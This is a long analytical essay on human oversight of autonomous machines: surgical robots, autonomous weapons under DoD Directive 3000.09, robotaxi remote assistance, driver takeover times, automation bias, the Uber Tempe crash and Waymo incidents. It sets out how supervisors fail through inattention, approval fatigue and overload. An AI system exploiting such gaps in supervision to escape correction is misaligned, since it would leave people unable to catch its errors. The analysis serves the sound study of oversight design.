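Lee and colleagues' count ends in December 2023, but *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* still relied on it in August 2026. The FDA has issued more clearances since the count ended. In 2026 it cleared a knee application for the Mako robot in February (FDA, *510(k) Premarket Notification*, 2026) and the TMINI again in March (Innolitics, *TMINI® Miniature Robotic System*, 2026). In June LEM Surgical (2026) announced another clearance for its spine robot, Dynamis. The count would be hard to update from the FDA's own categories, because the agency files both knee robots as "stereotaxic instruments", a class legally described as a rigid frame for positioning probes in the brain or another part of the nervous system.

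The clearest sign of movement towards plan approval is Monogram, a knee robot whose semi-autonomous version the FDA cleared in March 2025. Its owner, Zimmer Biomet (2026), said in February that a "surgeon-guided, fully autonomous" version was in clinical trials, and MedTech Dive reports a planned launch in late 2027 or early 2028. A robot can be both surgeon-guided and fully autonomous if the guidance consists of the plan. In November Zimmer Biomet promoted the general idea with the slogan "transfer surgeon burden, not control". It describes the machine as carrying out defined surgical tasks autonomously under the surgeon's oversight.

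All these robots have a plan that a surgeon can inspect, usually a shape drawn on a scan. A learned policy such as SRT-H picks its next step from the live image instead of following a drawn plan, so a surgeon could approve only the task.

### Approving a class of targets

A surgeon approves a plan for one patient, but someone who activates an autonomous weapon may never have seen its target. They approve a target profile (a description that the weapon's sensors can match), an area and a period of time. For example, the Israeli Harpy drone, which dates from the early 1990s, detects and attacks radar emitters. The person who launches it decides to attack radars of a certain kind in a certain place, and the drone finds the particular radar.

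The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) includes limits of this sort. Weapons must complete their attacks within a timeframe and geographic area that match the intentions of commander and operator, and otherwise break off or obtain further input. The directive sorts weapons by who selects the target:

| Category | Definition in the directive | What the operator approves |
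|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | "Intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected | A particular target or group |
| Autonomous | Once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" | A class of targets, within limits |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | An autonomous weapon whose operator can intervene and end an attack before unacceptable damage occurs | A class of targets, with a chance to stop |

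Under these definitions, a missile that finds its own target can count as semi-autonomous. Suppose an operator sees a formation of six enemy tanks and fires a homing munition towards it. The munition's seeker switches on only after launch and picks one of the tanks, and the munition steers into it. The directive classes such munitions as semi-autonomous, provided that the operator selected the group and that tactics and procedures "maximize the probability" that the seeker will find only members of that group when it switches on.

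The group must be a discrete one, such as a particular formation of tanks or flight of aircraft, not a model of tank. If the same operator fired the same munition over a ridge in the hope that it would find some tanks, no one would have selected a group, and the munition would be acting as an autonomous weapon. Its hardware and software would be identical in both cases. The difference is what the operator knew about the place where the seeker would activate, which no one could discover by examining the weapon.

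This is a defensible place to draw the line, because a person who launches a missile knowing that only six enemy tanks are within its seeker's view has made the most important decision, and it may not matter which of the six the missile hits. But the label depends on a forecast of where the tanks will be, and weapons with that label can skip the senior review that many autonomous weapons need.

### The 2026 dispute over the definitions

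These categories became politically contentious in 2026. In February the Pentagon clashed with the AI company Anthropic over the use of its model, Claude, in fully autonomous weapons. A presidential memorandum later gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argues that the definitions are basically sound but that some systems no longer fit clearly into one category.

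Some cases are disputed because facts are missing. A 2021 United Nations report described the possible autonomous use of the Turkish Kargu-2 drone in Libya, and some analysts concluded that it had been fully autonomous there. The manufacturer disputes this and says a human operator is meant to carry out its precision strikes. Better definitions would not settle what happened in Libya. If Ukrainian intelligence is right that Russia's V2U drone can select and attack targets with no operator, the existing definition covers it.

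Anduril's Altius drones show a problem with the directive's wording. They can recognize and track targets by themselves, and the company has marketed them as having an operator "on the loop". Yet its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must make the final call on whether to attack, which would put the human in the loop. The directive defines a weapon as autonomous if it *can* select and engage targets, and as semi-autonomous if its makers or users *intend* it to engage only what an operator has selected. A drone that can do both but isn't permitted to could meet both definitions. The directive partly deals with this by treating weapons that have both modes of operation as autonomous for purposes of approval. The classification then depends on whether the autonomous mode is intended, which may depend on a setting and a policy that a commander can change.

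Just Security also asks where the directive would place software that recommends whole courses of action to commanders, which the company Scale AI calls "agentic warfare". The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon already lets the machine identify potential targets and bring them to the operator's attention, as long as the operator selects among them. An operator who accepts every suggestion would satisfy this rule. The directive's categories depend on who formally selects the target, so they would not distinguish this operator from one who examined each target independently.

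### Choosing a destination

A robotaxi passenger approves even less than the operator of a homing munition. The passenger approves only a destination, and the car's software controls when to change lanes, how fast to approach a crossing and whether to use a gap in oncoming traffic. A driver who has to confirm each lane change approves that specific act.

The passenger can usually change the destination or ask to get out, but this control over the trip has almost no bearing on safety. Two cars could take the same passenger to the same address, one cautiously and one dangerously, and the passenger would have approved the same thing in both cases. The passenger also hasn't checked anything like a surgical plan. The decisions that could injure a cyclist belong to the company that designed and operates the car, and the passenger's consent to the trip does not make them human decisions in any useful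 sense.

### When the world no longer matches the plan

The case for plan approval is strong when a competent person has studied the plan and the machine follows it accurately. A surgeon who approves such a plan has decided where to cut, even though the robot makes the cuts. But if conditions stop matching the plan, the approval covers an action that nobody has considered, unless the machine or a person detects the mismatch in time.

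The CyberKnife robot often tracks a tumour through an implanted marker, and clinicians approve the plan assuming the marker will stay in place relative to the tumour. If a lone marker drifts, the robot can track it accurately while the beam misses part of the tumour. A cough can stop the treatment by disturbing the robot's breathing model, but a drifting marker may not, because the X-ray checks on that model also rely on the marker. According to *A Quality Control Procedure for Single Fiducial Tracking of Lung Lesions*, clinicians cannot verify a single marker's position relative to the tumour before treatment. Its procedure uses the spine as a second reference to check roughly whether the marker has moved. It sets no absolute threshold for an acceptable shift, because the relationship between spine and tumour varies from patient to patient, so a person has to judge each case.

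Just Security describes a battlefield equivalent. A brigade launches a swarm of drones against a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. The swarm counts as semi-autonomous at launch because the commander has selected a specific target group. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the swarm now searches the area for individual tanks, it may find members of the original formation, tanks from another unit, or a crew trying to surrender. The directive doesn't make clear whether the commander's original approval still applies.

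Limits on time and area may not help, since the drones could stay within both and still be searching for targets the commander never selected. The approval would need a further condition, such as breaking off the attack if the formation is no longer recognizable, and the drones would have to detect that reliably. Otherwise the decision has to go back to a person who can see the scattered tanks and respond before the drones attack.

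## Whether a supervisor can notice and react in time

Handing a decision back to a person helps only if that person can understand the situation and act before the machine does. A commander may have minutes before a swarm of drones reaches the scattered tanks, while a driver whose car has misjudged a cyclist may have two or three seconds. Researchers have measured how long people take to respond most thoroughly in cars. They call this delay *takeover time*, and it runs from a request to intervene or a visible hazard to the person's first effective control input.

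### How long drivers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. In a typical study, a simulated car drives itself until an alarm sounds or an obstacle appears, and the researchers time how long the driver takes to brake, steer or press a button. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds. At 40 miles an hour, a car travels about 49 metres in that time, before it begins to slow down or turn.

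The mean times behind this average ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across experiments, largely because drivers take longer when they have more time, so the average is not a fixed human limit. The slowest mean came from a study in which the car counted down a minute to the handover. An earlier review that Zhang and colleagues cite found an average of 1.14 seconds when drivers had 3 seconds to respond, and 3.04 seconds when they had 7. Hurried drivers can evidently respond quickly, but they may not handle the car well. Anything under 7 seconds is too short for a fully distracted driver to take over successfully, according to one review, and 10 seconds is adequate, according to another.

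How quickly a driver reacts also depends on what they were doing beforehand. Holding a phone or other device added 1.33 seconds on average, during which a car at 40 miles an hour travels another 24 metres. Having their eyes closed added 1.19 seconds, though few studies tested this.

The real delays could well be longer. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car, and all of them appeared by 2018, when few participants can have had years of experience with automated driving. In *Transition from automated to manual driving* (2020), Martens and Zhang warn that averages hide individuals who took much longer, and that collisions happen among these outliers. They add that the analysis measured how quickly drivers took over, not how well. If a driver grabs the wheel after two seconds and swerves into the next lane, that counts as a fast takeover.

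Other robots leave a supervisor even less time to react. In one of the experiments with the quickest reactions, drivers braked an average of 0.87 seconds after a conspicuous red stop sign appeared. MonoRace, the racing drone that reached about 100 km/h, would travel 24 metres in that time at that speed. CyberKnife corrects its aim too quickly for a clinician to veto a single movement, though the clinician can halt the treatment.

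### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

More time does not guarantee a better decision. In March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to base, killing both crew members. The Patriot's software had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radar. According to the British board of inquiry, the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, which is more than 20 times the average takeover time in a car.

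The crew had a chance to say no but no good reason to doubt the classification. The Tornado's identification signal did not reach them, and they had an incomplete picture of the airspace because their battery's communications equipment was still in transit. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its course changed. Ten days later, another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

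In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the crew that fired on the Tornado had causal power but poor epistemic access: they could have held fire, but they knew too little about the situation. More time would probably have helped, but only by bringing new information. A rule requiring human approval for each shot would have made no difference, because a human had approved this one.

### Watching for something rare

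Supervisors also have to be paying attention when they are needed. During the Second World War, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a pointer step around a blank dial for two hours and report occasional double steps. They missed noticeably more double steps after the first half hour, a decline psychologists call the *vigilance decrement*. Mackworth's volunteers had something to report every few minutes on average, but the supervisor of a reliable robot may go weeks without needing to intervene.

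In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation makes it harder for a supervisor to notice and react in time. Engineers automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the rest, which includes watching the machine and taking over when it fails. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) summarizes the irony that operators lose more skill and awareness as a system becomes more capable, so they are least prepared when they are most needed. The paper applies this to software agents that ask users to approve their actions, where constant prompts produce "approval fatigue" and people stop reading what they approve. It is a position paper and contains no measurements of robot supervisors, but a surgeon or drone operator who confirms hundreds of routine steps has the same reasons to stop checking them.

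### Six seconds in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber required the car's safety operator, Rafaela Vasquez, to watch the road, keep her hands hovering over the steering wheel and intervene in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and cameras in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

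| Seconds before impact | Software | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drives at about 44 mph | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches several times between "vehicle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path | Still looking down |
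| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the car's path, and plans to steer around her | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle fully in the car's path; finds it can no longer steer around her; holds back braking for one second | Looks up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages as Vasquez takes the wheel | Starts to steer left |
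| 0.7 after impact | Disengaged | Brakes |

The software tracked Herzberg for more than five seconds without correctly predicting her path. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions. It also could not predict that a pedestrian would start crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber's operators routinely met such pedestrians and trained for them.

Uber's engineers added the one-second pause because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. When avoiding a collision required harder braking than they allowed, the software waited a second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when the pause began. If braking within the limit still could not prevent the collision after the pause, the software would only slow the car gently, because the engineers had ruled out braking hard merely to soften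 an impact. The first alert about Herzberg came when the car was less than 4 metres from her.

Vasquez therefore received no warning that the software had failed for four seconds to identify an object ahead of her. Uber expected operators to step in only when a collision was imminent, not whenever the software misclassified an object. Operators therefore had to recognize an emergency unaided, when they had the least time left to react.

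An attentive operator could probably have reacted in time. The NTSB estimated that someone watching the road would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see Herzberg and begin to respond. Zhang and colleagues collected studies in which drivers had to monitor the road, and the average takeover in them took 2.14 seconds. That is near the low end of the NTSB's range, so even a conscientious operator would have had little time to spare.

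Vasquez spent 34 percent of the time that the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the console, and a phone she had with her streamed a television show for the entire trip. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash and described her distraction as a typical effect of *automation complacency*, inadequate monitoring by someone who has come to rely on a machine. The NTSB cites research that found people are worse at detecting failures in systems that seldom fail. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving.

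Uber had removed other protections. About five months before the crash, it cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, which allowed it to run more cars. It filmed the operator but rarely reviewed the recordings. It also switched off Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two companies' radars could interfere with each other.

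### Who answered for the crash

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide and declined to charge Uber. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and the Maricopa County Superior Court's *Sentencing Order* (2023) placed her on supervised probation. The probation lasts three years, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Her lawyers said the show was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat while she looked at a work messaging program on another phone. They also argued that Uber had made a crash inevitable by sending her out alone. The prosecutor replied that she had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road.

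Vasquez broke a clear rule against phone use, and Uber had dismissed nine operators for breaking it in the year before the crash. But Uber had caught 18 operators using phones in that period despite checking infrequently, so it had reason to know that its safeguard was unreliable. *Artificial Intelligence and The Problem of Autonomy*, a 2019 article by the legal scholar Simon Chesterman, argues that a passive backup driver satisfies the "legal fiction" that a car has a driver, but is unlikely to stay attentive enough to take over in an emergency. The criminal case settled what Vasquez should have done, but not whether a company may rely on a person to do for hours what people are known to do badly. Litigation over Tesla's driver-assistance system has raised the same question.

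### When people believe the machine

Even an alert supervisor can miss an error because of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The Patriot crew's trust in a false classification is a plausible example.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested for automation bias in a representative sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants did an identification task in a national-security scenario, with advice from either an AI system or a human. The researchers varied how competent they said the adviser was. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge of AI tended to rely too much on its advice, and this bias levelled off among people who knew the most. Task difficulty, general trust in AI and the adviser's described competence also affected the results.

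This pattern matters for training, because a short course might turn a wary beginner into a trusting one. The experiment can't prove this, since it compared people who already differed in knowledge and didn't train anyone. The participants were also members of the public. Horowitz and Kahn saw no reason to expect very different attitudes from the real decision-makers in their scenario, but survey participants don't face the pressure of an approaching aircraft or a commander waiting for an answer.

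People sometimes trust machines too little. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that participants gave AI predictions too little weight, mainly because they overestimated the accuracy of their own judgement. Participants also put in less effort when the AI's confidence was high. Both findings can hold because people may think less about such cases, yet still undervalue advice on the cases they do think about. High-confidence errors would then be the hardest to catch. In Tempe, the software's classification of what it had detected was uncertain, but the operator had no way to see this.

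Agarwal and colleagues' best policy let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and gave the uncertain ones to people. This is a sensible use of limited attention in fact-checking. In surgery or war, however, it would leave no person to catch the AI's confident errors before they caused harm. The policy is also incompatible with a promise that a person makes every final decision.

### Losing the skill to take over

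A supervisor who notices an error still has to be able to do the task. The most direct evidence that routine use of AI can weaken a medical skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025) studied colonoscopies that 19 experienced endoscopists performed without AI, before and after their four Polish centres introduced it to highlight suspicious growths. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of these patients in the three months before AI was introduced and in 22.4 percent in the three months after.

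That is a fall of about a fifth. The study was observational, so differences in patients or workload between the two periods could explain part of the decline. It also did not measure whether the doctors' performance recovered after a longer period without AI.

The result applies only partly to surgery. A surgeon who supervises a robot must also spot trouble on a video image, such as an instrument closing on the wrong duct, which resembles searching for adenomas. But the endoscopists kept handling the instrument themselves, so the study did not measure the loss of manual skill. A surgeon who leaves the stitching to a robot would get less practice at both spotting trouble and stitching. The colonoscopy figures might therefore understate the problem, but they cannot be used to estimate how quickly surgeons' skills would decline.

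More reliable robots could make surgeons' loss of manual skill harder to notice. Surgeons who sometimes have to abandon a knee robot and finish by hand stay in practice. If a future robot failed only once in a thousand operations, a surgeon who performed 100 a year would have to take over about once a decade. Patients would be safer overall, but those whose robot failed would depend on someone who had not operated by hand for years. Hospitals could reduce this risk by having surgeons do some operations by hand or practise on simulators, though this would take up some of the time the robot was meant to save.

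### Why good reviewers look bad

Even an alert, skilled reviewer has a problem when the machine is usually right. Suppose a system makes 10,000 recommendations, of which 10 are wrong, and the reviewer catches 70 percent of the errors and rejects only 2 percent of the sound recommendations.

| | Reviewer rejects | Reviewer accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Sound recommendations | about 200 | about 9,790 | 9,990 |
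| Total | about 207 | about 9,793 | 10,000 |

The reviewer catches most of the machine's errors, but only 7 of some 207 vetoes are right. This reviewer therefore lowers the share of correct final decisions from 99.9 percent to about 98 percent.

The review is worthwhile if one uncaught error does more harm than about 29 unnecessary vetoes. It is clearly worthwhile if each veto delays an operation by a minute and each uncaught error results in a cut bile duct. An unnecessary veto is more harmful when it stops a car in fast traffic or ends knee surgery with the bone half-milled.

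Organizations have reasons to discourage vetoes even where the review is worthwhile. Like the van supervisor's stops, every veto causes disruption that a manager can measure, while the accident that a correct veto prevents never appears in the records. A manager who tracks how often reviewers are right when they overrule the machine will conclude that they should overrule it less often.

Suppose the reviewer responds by objecting less readily, and now catches only 3 of the 10 errors but wrongly rejects just 20 sound recommendations. Vetoes drop from 207 to 23, and the share that are right rises from about 3 to 13 percent. Both measures improve, but four more errors go through. Uber's engineers made a similar trade-off in software when they delayed braking to avoid false alarms.

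The same arithmetic can also give a reviewer strong reason to doubt an alarm. A US Defense Science Board task force later noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the 2003 war, while Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles. If software mistook one sortie in a thousand for a missile, it would raise 41 false alarms, compared with nine real missiles. A crew that knew this would have reason to look for a second sign before firing, but it would have to be trained to do so, and real missiles would leave it little time.

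### What alerts, monitoring and training can do

Human supervision can still work, because designers can change the conditions under which people supervise. Zhang and colleagues compared conditions within the same studies and found some substantial effects.

| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| The car requests a takeover, compared with no request | 0.58 seconds faster |
| The request uses sound or vibration, compared with a visual signal only | 1.41 seconds faster |
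| The driver takes over for the second time, compared with the first | 1.00 second faster |
| The driver can anticipate the request | 0.54 seconds faster |

The figures for sound, vibration and anticipation rest on five or fewer studies each. After one rehearsal, drivers took over 18 metres sooner at 40 miles an hour, which is encouraging for training. But they made the second attempt in the same driving session or soon after it, so the result does not show that the benefit lasts for months.

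An alert works only if the machine detects a problem early enough for the supervisor to react. Volvo simulated how its standard safety systems would have handled the Tempe crash if Uber had left them on. They would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact. Even with the hardest braking the road allowed, the driver would have had to brake within about 1.4 seconds of the warning to stop before hitting Herzberg. That is possible for someone who is ready, but it is well below the average of 2.25 seconds in the urgent situations that Zhang and colleagues reviewed. With no response from the driver, Volvo's automatic braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 simulated variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked ideally, but automatic braking that didn't need the driver's permission would probably still have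 protected Herzberg better than an alert.

Driver monitoring is meant to keep operators attentive before a hazard appears. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had installed a camera that alerted operators and reported them to a supervisor if they looked away from the road for several seconds. It also brought back the second operator, expanded training and limited time in the driver's seat to 4 hours per shift. The NTSB thought these measures began to address the failures of oversight, but it did not measure their effect. A camera can detect where operators are looking, but a bored operator can stare at the road without taking much in. Mitchell and colleagues propose rotating overseers and deliberately adding steps that make people stop and think. This might help with boredom, but they have not tested these proposals either.

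Uber also reduced its top testing speed from 45 to 25 miles an hour, which helps however attentive the operator is. A hazard 50 metres ahead is about 2.5 seconds away at the higher speed and 4.5 seconds away at the lower one. Those two extra seconds are more than any alert provided in Zhang and colleagues' comparison. A surgical robot can often slow down too, but an armed drone under fire or a car in motorway traffic usually cannot.

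## One supervisor for many machines

The safety operator in Tempe had one car to watch. A company that runs thousands of driverless cars shares each remote worker among dozens of them, partly because paying one person per car would save little compared with paying drivers. *Fan-out* is researchers' term for the number of machines one person can supervise without neglecting any.

### How to calculate fan-out

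Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start from the time a robot can be left alone. *Neglect time* is how long a machine keeps working acceptably without human attention. *Interaction time* is how long a person then needs to set it right. The usual formula is:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Suppose a robot works alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of help. During those nine minutes, the supervisor can help nine other robots for a minute each, so she can run ten in total. The "plus one" is the robot she is helping at the moment. A surgeon who must hold the override button while a robot mills bone has a fan-out of one, because the robot's neglect time is zero.

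Olsen and Wood explain in *Fan-out* that fan-out rises when robots tolerate longer neglect or when interactions are shorter. In the example, either doubling the neglect time or halving the interaction time would give 19 robots. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) accordingly treat interface design alongside the robot's autonomy in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*. A company can shorten interactions, and so assign more machines to each person, by giving staff a better screen or less time to think.

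The formula gives a ceiling that no real supervisor reaches. At full fan-out she is busy every second, which works only if each request for help arrives just as she finishes the last. Real requests bunch together. Suppose requests arrive at random from a large fleet and take a minute each on average. In the standard model of such a queue, requests wait an average of one minute if the supervisor is busy half the time, and nine minutes if she is busy 90 percent of the time.

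Pooling supervisors greatly shortens waits. If 70 supervisors share one queue and each is busy 90 percent of the time, the average wait is only two or three seconds, because one of them is nearly always about to finish. This holds only if requests arrive independently, which they don't when one event confuses many cars at once.

### What Waymo's agents decide

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, uses a pool of this kind. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that, as of 17 February 2026, the company had a fleet of 3,000 vehicles and about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any given time, or roughly 43 vehicles per agent. The figure of 70 covers only agents on duty at one time, although some news reports give it as the number Waymo employs. The fleet has since passed 3,800 vehicles, according to Jalopnik's *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare*, so the ratio may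 have changed.

There are 43 cars for each agent, but the agents do not continuously watch any of them. In *remote assistance*, a person at a distance advises a vehicle that continues to drive itself. When a Waymo car's software encounters an ambiguous situation, it sends a question to the pool of agents. An agent with the right certification answers, then moves on to another car.

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their remote staff work. The published replies begin with one from the driverless-truck company Aurora, Interiano (2026), *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*. In its reply, Waymo describes tasks ranging from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. A senior team in the United States also handles collisions, police and towing. This team has a tool that can prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at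 2 miles an hour, but Waymo had never used it outside training when it replied.

A Waymo car does not have to follow an agent's advice. In one example from Waymo, a car received a suggested route but delayed taking it because a cyclist was about to cross. Agents answer a car's question in "a matter of seconds" on average, and the car keeps making its own decisions in the meantime. In the vast majority of cases, the software resolves the question before an agent replies.

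Final authority over the driving therefore lies with the software and the company that designed it. An agent who isn't watching can't veto a lane change, so the human is out of the loop for most of a journey. The human is in the loop only when a car waits for an answer, and then only for that question. The NTSB reports that after a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica at low speed, causing minor injuries, an agent called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, but by then the driving decisions that affected the student had already been made.

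There is a good case for this arrangement, because a person who joins by video link and has not seen the previous ten seconds should not be responsible for emergency braking. Answering questions also spares agents the long, uneventful monitoring that wears down attention. Waymo is open about this division of labour, as the title of its article shows. It would be misleading only to cite the 70 agents as proof that humans keep the final decision.

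### What seven companies disclosed

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, compares the companies. The table combines its figures with information from the companies' own letters. The delay is the time a signal takes to travel one way, in milliseconds (ms).

| Company | Location of remote staff | What they can do | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | Advise | Not given |
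| May Mobility | Michigan | Approve or suggest a manoeuvre | 100–140 ms; 500 ms at worst |
| Motional | Nevada | Approve or suggest a path | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it |
| Nuro | United States | Give limited, structured input | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Texas, California | Advise, change the path, drive at up to 10 mph | Not given |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | Advise | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad |
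| Zoox | United States | Advise | 333 ms at worst |

Tesla is the exception because its staff may drive a car directly as a last resort. The car must be stationary when they take over, and according to Tesla's letter, the car's software must also grant them access. Waymo claims that some of its Chinese rivals also drive cars remotely.

Markey's office treats the delays as a serious danger and cites research suggesting that 300 ms can make remote driving unsafe. It acknowledges that nobody has established a comparable limit for remote assistance. The delay probably matters less for advice than the report implies, because a quarter of a second adds little to the seconds an agent needs to look at the scene and answer, and the car is often standing still. The delay matters more when a person steers remotely. At 10 miles an hour, a car travels about 1.3 metres in 300 ms. Tesla, the only company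 in the group that allows remote driving, gave no figure for its delay.

About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines. They hold Philippine driving licences, not American ones, and Waymo says it trains them in local road rules. The other companies keep their remote staff in the United States. Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility requires a 10-minute break after every 75 minutes. Waymo measures its agents on correctness and handling time, so an agent who pauses to recheck a difficult scene may score better on correctness but worse on handling time.

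None of the seven companies would disclose how often its cars request help. This omission matters more than the staffing ratio, which Waymo also calls confidential, although dividing its published fleet size by its published number of agents gives 43 cars per agent. Fan-out, the number of cars one person can supervise, depends on how long a car can go without help, which the staffing ratio does not show.

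Waymo's ratio of cars to agents doesn't show how often its cars need help. Its published mileage is more than 4 million miles a week, or nearly 24,000 miles an hour. With 70 agents working at a time, that is about 340 miles for every hour an agent works. If each answer took ten seconds, the agents could answer a question for roughly every mile driven, but they could also be idle most of the day.

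Some evidence suggests the need for remote help is falling. Waymo says its cars make fewer requests per mile than they used to. Motional reports that help with unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6 percent. But these figures are shares, so the total number of interactions may not have fallen.

### When every car asks at once

Suppose each car works for 60 minutes between requests and each request takes one minute. Each agent can then cover 61 cars, and 70 agents can cover 4,270, well above the size of Waymo's fleet in February. If something in the city makes the cars request help after every five minutes of work, each agent can cover only six cars, and all 70 can cover 420. These values are assumptions, but they show how a fleet with more than enough agents can become badly understaffed when its cars request help more often.

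Something similar happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of the city and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes to ask an agent for confirmation before crossing. In a filing with California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) gives this sequence:

- From about noon, cars met dark signals without notable problems.
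- At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation began to far exceed their usual volume, and answers slowed down. Some cars stood at junctions while they waited.
- At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended its ride service and sped up its efforts to park the cars or bring them back.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo vehicles spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the regulator's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. In more than 96 percent of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo says the total includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion. Its cars also successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

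The filing suggests that several accounts, including those of the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), mistook the number of stops for the number of cars when they reported more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Even so, Fortune (2025) reported that some robotaxis stopped in the middle of junctions and other cars had to swerve around them. SFCTA says the stalled vehicles delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire.

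The city's emergency staff could not easily reach a person either. They called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, according to the city's emergency director, quoted in The Voice of San Francisco, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo told city supervisors that the surge in requests from cars had slowed the hotline too. A California law requires that, by July 2026, a human answer such calls within 30 seconds.

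When cities share a pool of remote agents, an emergency in one city can also delay help in the others. Suppose 829 cars in a fleet of 3,000 ask for help every five minutes, the rest ask once an hour, and 70 agents answer requests in order of arrival, taking one minute each. If this continued, the average wait would settle at about 14 minutes for every car, including those in cities with working lights. Waymo could avoid some of these delays by putting urgent requests first or calling in more staff. At the hearing, it declined to give its ratio of remote staff to vehicles or to say how many people it had added for surges.

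Waymo's main technical remedy was to have its cars ask people for confirmation less often. It now marks a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context. The company says it introduced the confirmations out of caution when its service was young and is now adapting them to its current scale. The change may well be right, given the 7,000 successful crossings. But Waymo reduced the checks because it had too few people to perform them when demand was highest, and the cars now make more of these decisions without a human.

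Waymo also set up an internal alert for sudden rises in requests, which should let it react before a queue builds. A post at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society recommends emergency planning that involves local officials and covers overwhelmed remote assistants and retrieval crews. The fan-out formula supports that advice, because staffing based on an ordinary day doesn't account for the conditions in which neglect time falls sharply.

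### The wrong answer in Austin

A quick answer from a remote agent can be wrong. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, approached a school bus from the opposite direction. The bus was picking up pupils, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. State law requires drivers to stop, and the Waymo car was the first vehicle to do so. This account comes from the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

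The car's software sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and an agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally. Nobody was hurt.

Markey's office cites the case to dispute the companies' assurance that their cars will ignore dangerous advice. The criticism is sound. A car can reject a suggested path when its sensors detect a cyclist there, but it has much less basis for rejecting the answer to a question it sent because its software was uncertain. In Austin the agent's answer determined what the car did, so the agent had more power over the outcome than the phrase "advice, not control" suggests.

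The agent had the power to decide but knew little about the situation. The agent had only just joined and was relying on a remote view of the scene, where other cars were driving past the bus. Investigators have not explained why the agent said no. Markey's office asks whether the agent lacked an American licence or saw outdated images, but the agent was in Michigan, so the case gives little support to the office's argument against overseas staff.

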